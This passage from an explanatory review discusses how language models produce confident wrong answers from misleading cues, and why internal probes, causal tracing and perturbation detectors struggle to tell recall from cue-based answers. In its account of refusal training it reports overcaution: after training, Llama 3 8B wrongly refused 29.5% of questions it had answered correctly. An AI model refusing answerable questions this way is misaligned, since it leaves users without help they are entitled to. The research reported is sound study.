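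J is a rough proxy for a misleading cue, because correct answers also share articles with the subject of the question, so real knowledge would produce some of the rise in confidence. The decline of the detectors is better evidence, though questions with a high J may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are. The surname experiment is stronger evidence about the cause, and the SimpleQA results make it plausible that something similar happens in large models.

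### Does a good learner have to be fooled?

Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified learner cannot avoid the problem. In their setup, people are points on a sphere, each with a yes-or-no label. In one region, a point's location predicts its label 99% of the time, much as a surname might predict a birthplace. In another region, the labels are random, so the only way to get them right is to memorise them. The learner uses kernel regression to fit a function to its training points. The size of the function's output is the learner's confidence, and the detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

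Suppose the learner fits all its training points exactly and also predicts new ones as well as possible. With enough data, its confidence approaches these values:

| | Point seen in training | New point |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable region | 1 | 0.98 |
| Coin-toss region | 1 | 0 |

The 0.98 is the 99% chance of one label minus the 1% chance of the other. The detector flags new points in the coin-toss region but misses those in the predictable region. A learner that memorised every point without generalising would be easy to check, because it would be confident only about points it had seen, but it would be useless on new ones.

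The proof assumes two possible labels, evenly spread points and a single threshold. It uses kernel regression, which matches neural networks only in a special limit where the networks are extremely wide. It also covers only confidence, so it doesn't rule out a probe that finds some other internal difference.

It also doesn't show that the learner's confidence is misplaced. An output of 0.98 corresponds to a 99% chance of being right, and in the predictable region the learner is right 99% of the time. A detector that flagged all its answers about new points there would flag 99 correct answers for every error. Confidence can accurately reflect how likely an answer is to be right without indicating where the answer came from. It can become misleading when the cases change, such as when a model that relies on Swedish names gets questions about the descendants of emigrants in Minnesota.

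### Tracing an answer through the layers

Saynova and colleagues looked for differences in how a model produces its answer. Their method, PRISM, sorts completions using three criteria:

- **Form.** The completion has to be the right type of thing, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace.
- **Stability.** It must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt. Completions that reach the top three for only one wording count as guesses.
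- **Cues.** The answer must not be one that a cue could explain. Three filters check whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, whether the model links the name to that place, and whether it gives the same answer when "He" or "She" replaces the name. The researchers also use page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact.

Of the 1,209 GPT-2 XL answers described earlier, 510 had a possible cue. The wording of the prompt alone could explain 335 of these, the person's name alone 155, and both together 20. The 510 include 172 of the 365 answers about little-read subjects. Saynova and colleagues count about 478 answers, or 40%, as likely recall.

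The filters show only that a cue was available. A model that had memorised Lindgren's life story would still link her name to Sweden, so PRISM would flag its answer.

To compare the groups, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and gives "Sweden" a probability of 60% (the numbers are invented). The researchers run the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens of her name, and the probability falls to 10%. They then repeat the noisy run but restore the original activity at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers to 40%, that spot accounts for

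(0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 60%

of the loss. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer depends on the name.

The map for recalled facts had a clear peak at the last token of the name, in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. Cue-based answers had no such peak and seemed to emerge in late feed-forward blocks at the end of the prompt. The late layers at the end of the prompt also mattered most for guesses.

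In a second test, Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt. This cut the probability of recalled answers by up to 80% but had little effect on cue-based ones. The small effect makes sense for answers that follow from the wording of the prompt, but it is puzzling for answers that follow from the name. They say that explaining it needs further analysis.

They also trained a small classifier to sort answers into recall, cue-based answers, guesses and ordinary text, using the causal tracing results. It was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It confused recall with cue-based answers, in either direction, in 80 of 500 cases for GPT-2 XL and in 40 for Llama 2 7B.

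The peak for recall can easily dominate the average of a mixed sample. When Saynova and colleagues combined roughly equal numbers of recalled facts, cue-based answers and guesses, the average map still peaked in the middle layers, even though the cue-based answers and guesses did not show that pattern on their own. Earlier researchers could therefore have concluded that facts are stored in the middle layers from samples in which many answers were not recalled.

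The groups may not be pure, because GPT-2 XL gave stable answers about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where the filters found no cue. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The maps also differed between high- and low-probability answers, so some of the differences between groups may reflect confidence.

### Recall or just a familiar name?

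The PRISM groups also differ in how familiar their subjects are. The recalled facts were about real subjects with plenty of page views, while the cue-based answers were about invented ones. A classifier could do well by recognising familiar names, even if it detected nothing about how the model found the answer.

Familiar names are easy to detect in a model's activity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, gave four Polish models the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of how concentrated the activity was, taken before the model produced any of its answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones just as well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists an even earlier signal: the vector that represents a name before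 the first layer processes it is shorter for unknown names.

Recognising a name is weak evidence that a model's answer is right. The smallest of Brzezinka's models, with 1.5 billion weights, separated famous athletes from invented ones very well, but under strict marking it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest, with 11 billion, did so for 19. Telling correct answers from incorrect ones about famous athletes was much harder than telling famous names from invented ones, and no internal measure did it consistently. Semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The familiarity signal almost never led the models to abstain. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged.

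Other work also warns against trusting a probe just because it is accurate. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart perfectly. But the tasks also differed in format, which explained the whole result. The same objection may apply to *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), which reports that disabling one set of circuits harmed factual recall but not reasoning, and that disabling another had the opposite effect. Its evidence comes from 30 factual questions and 30 puzzles, mainly from linguistics olympiads, and the two sets differ in much more than whether they need a stored fact.

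Detecting a model's errors may not require access to its internals. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer text detected errors in ordinary generation at least as well as probes did. Probes had an advantage when the model had to judge whether an ant following directions on a grid would end up at a given position, a task where the text of a proposed answer could not reveal whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost no signal.

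For recall, behaviour may be more informative than a probe. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning often helped models recall facts they had stored, but it recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. The successes on unstored facts could include lucky guesses and cue-based answers.

### The same route to a wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are small but newer than GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. They collected 12,293 answers to prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace would be an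 associated error, because the model strongly links him with the city.

The next table gives the AUROC of five detectors for Llama 3 8B, each tested on telling one group of errors from correct answers.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
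| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Causal tests gave nearly the same map for associated errors as for correct answers, including at places the researchers had not used to define the groups. So the internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, and are much weaker evidence of whether the answer is true.

Refusal training had the same limits. After Llama 3 8B was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new questions of that kind.

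Associated errors made up only about one in six of all errors (1,406 of 8,787). They were concentrated among well-known subjects, where they made up 14% of all answers, compared with 1% for the least-known. Fame alone probably doesn't explain stable errors, though. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that a subject's popularity did not predict which wrong answers stay the same across runs (AUROC 0.41).

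### Do the findings conflict?

Wang and colleagues found that detectors fail when a cue is strong, while Saynova and colleagues found that recall and cue-based answers look different inside a model. Both findings can be right, mainly because PRISM leaves out the hardest case, in which the model knows the answer and a cue also points to it. PRISM counts an answer as recall only if no cue points to it, so "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren would not count. In the surname experiment at ρ = 0.9, the cue points to the right city for nine in ten of the people the model was trained on. The model may then arrive at the same answer in much the same way for known people and strangers.

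The probe results are harder to reconcile. Brzezinka could separate known names from unknown ones almost perfectly, but Wang and colleagues' linear probe could not when surnames were predictive. This is probably because the known and unknown names differed more in Brzezinka's study, which compared celebrities, who appear in huge amounts of text, with people who appear in little or none. Wang and colleagues' known people appeared in 50 short texts each, and many of the strangers differed from them only in a middle name. A strong surname cue also reduces the training pressure on a model to learn about the individual.

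Real questions about candidates for county judge are probably closer to Brzezinka's case, since such names are rare in the training text. A familiarity probe could then detect that a model has little or nothing stored about a candidate, in which case any stable answer is likely to rest on a cue. The probe would flag right and wrong answers alike, and miss associated errors about famous people. For models such as GPT-5, companies would have to run it themselves, because outsiders cannot read those models' internal activity.

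### Disturbing the answer instead of reading it

Cues can also override facts that a model has stored. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time with little reasoning and 6% with more. For 61% of the errors it made with little reasoning, it correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, was wrong about 3% of the time.

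The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so they were not simply choosing the more famous name. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations caused the errors, such as a link between one scientist and an award both had won.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, built a detector for such errors that changes the prompt and measures the effect. In one of their examples, the model must decide whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it links him more strongly with Warner Bros.

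The detector blanks out each key phrase in turn, removes one that strongly affects the choice, and repeats the test on the rest. The size of the first effect is not enough to identify an error, because right answers depended on single phrases about as much as wrong ones did, but the model's answer after the removal is more informative. If "Warner Bros." had led the model to a wrong answer, the model switches to Stewart once the phrase is gone, based on the fact about the All-Stars. If the first answer was right, removing the fact it depended on tends to leave the model with no clear preference.

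A classifier trained on these reactions did much better than the usual detectors on questions about scientists where Llama 3.1 8B demonstrably knew the facts:

| Detector | Scientists, facts known | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Removing phrases | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Best probe | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The same classifier scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without further training. It was weaker on maths problems, perhaps because those errors build up over several steps instead of coming from one misleading phrase.

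Tong and colleagues also tested where such associations come from. They trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people, varying how often the texts linked a shared fact to one person and not the other. The more lopsided the texts were, the more the fact shifted the models' choices towards the person it was linked to more often.

The method needs access to the model's internals, many runs per question and a second candidate answer for comparison. It also depends on the model having stored better information than the cue provides. On the full set of questions about scientists, which included facts the model did not know, the method's score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. If a model has stored nothing about either candidate for county judge, removing the cue cannot reveal the right answer.
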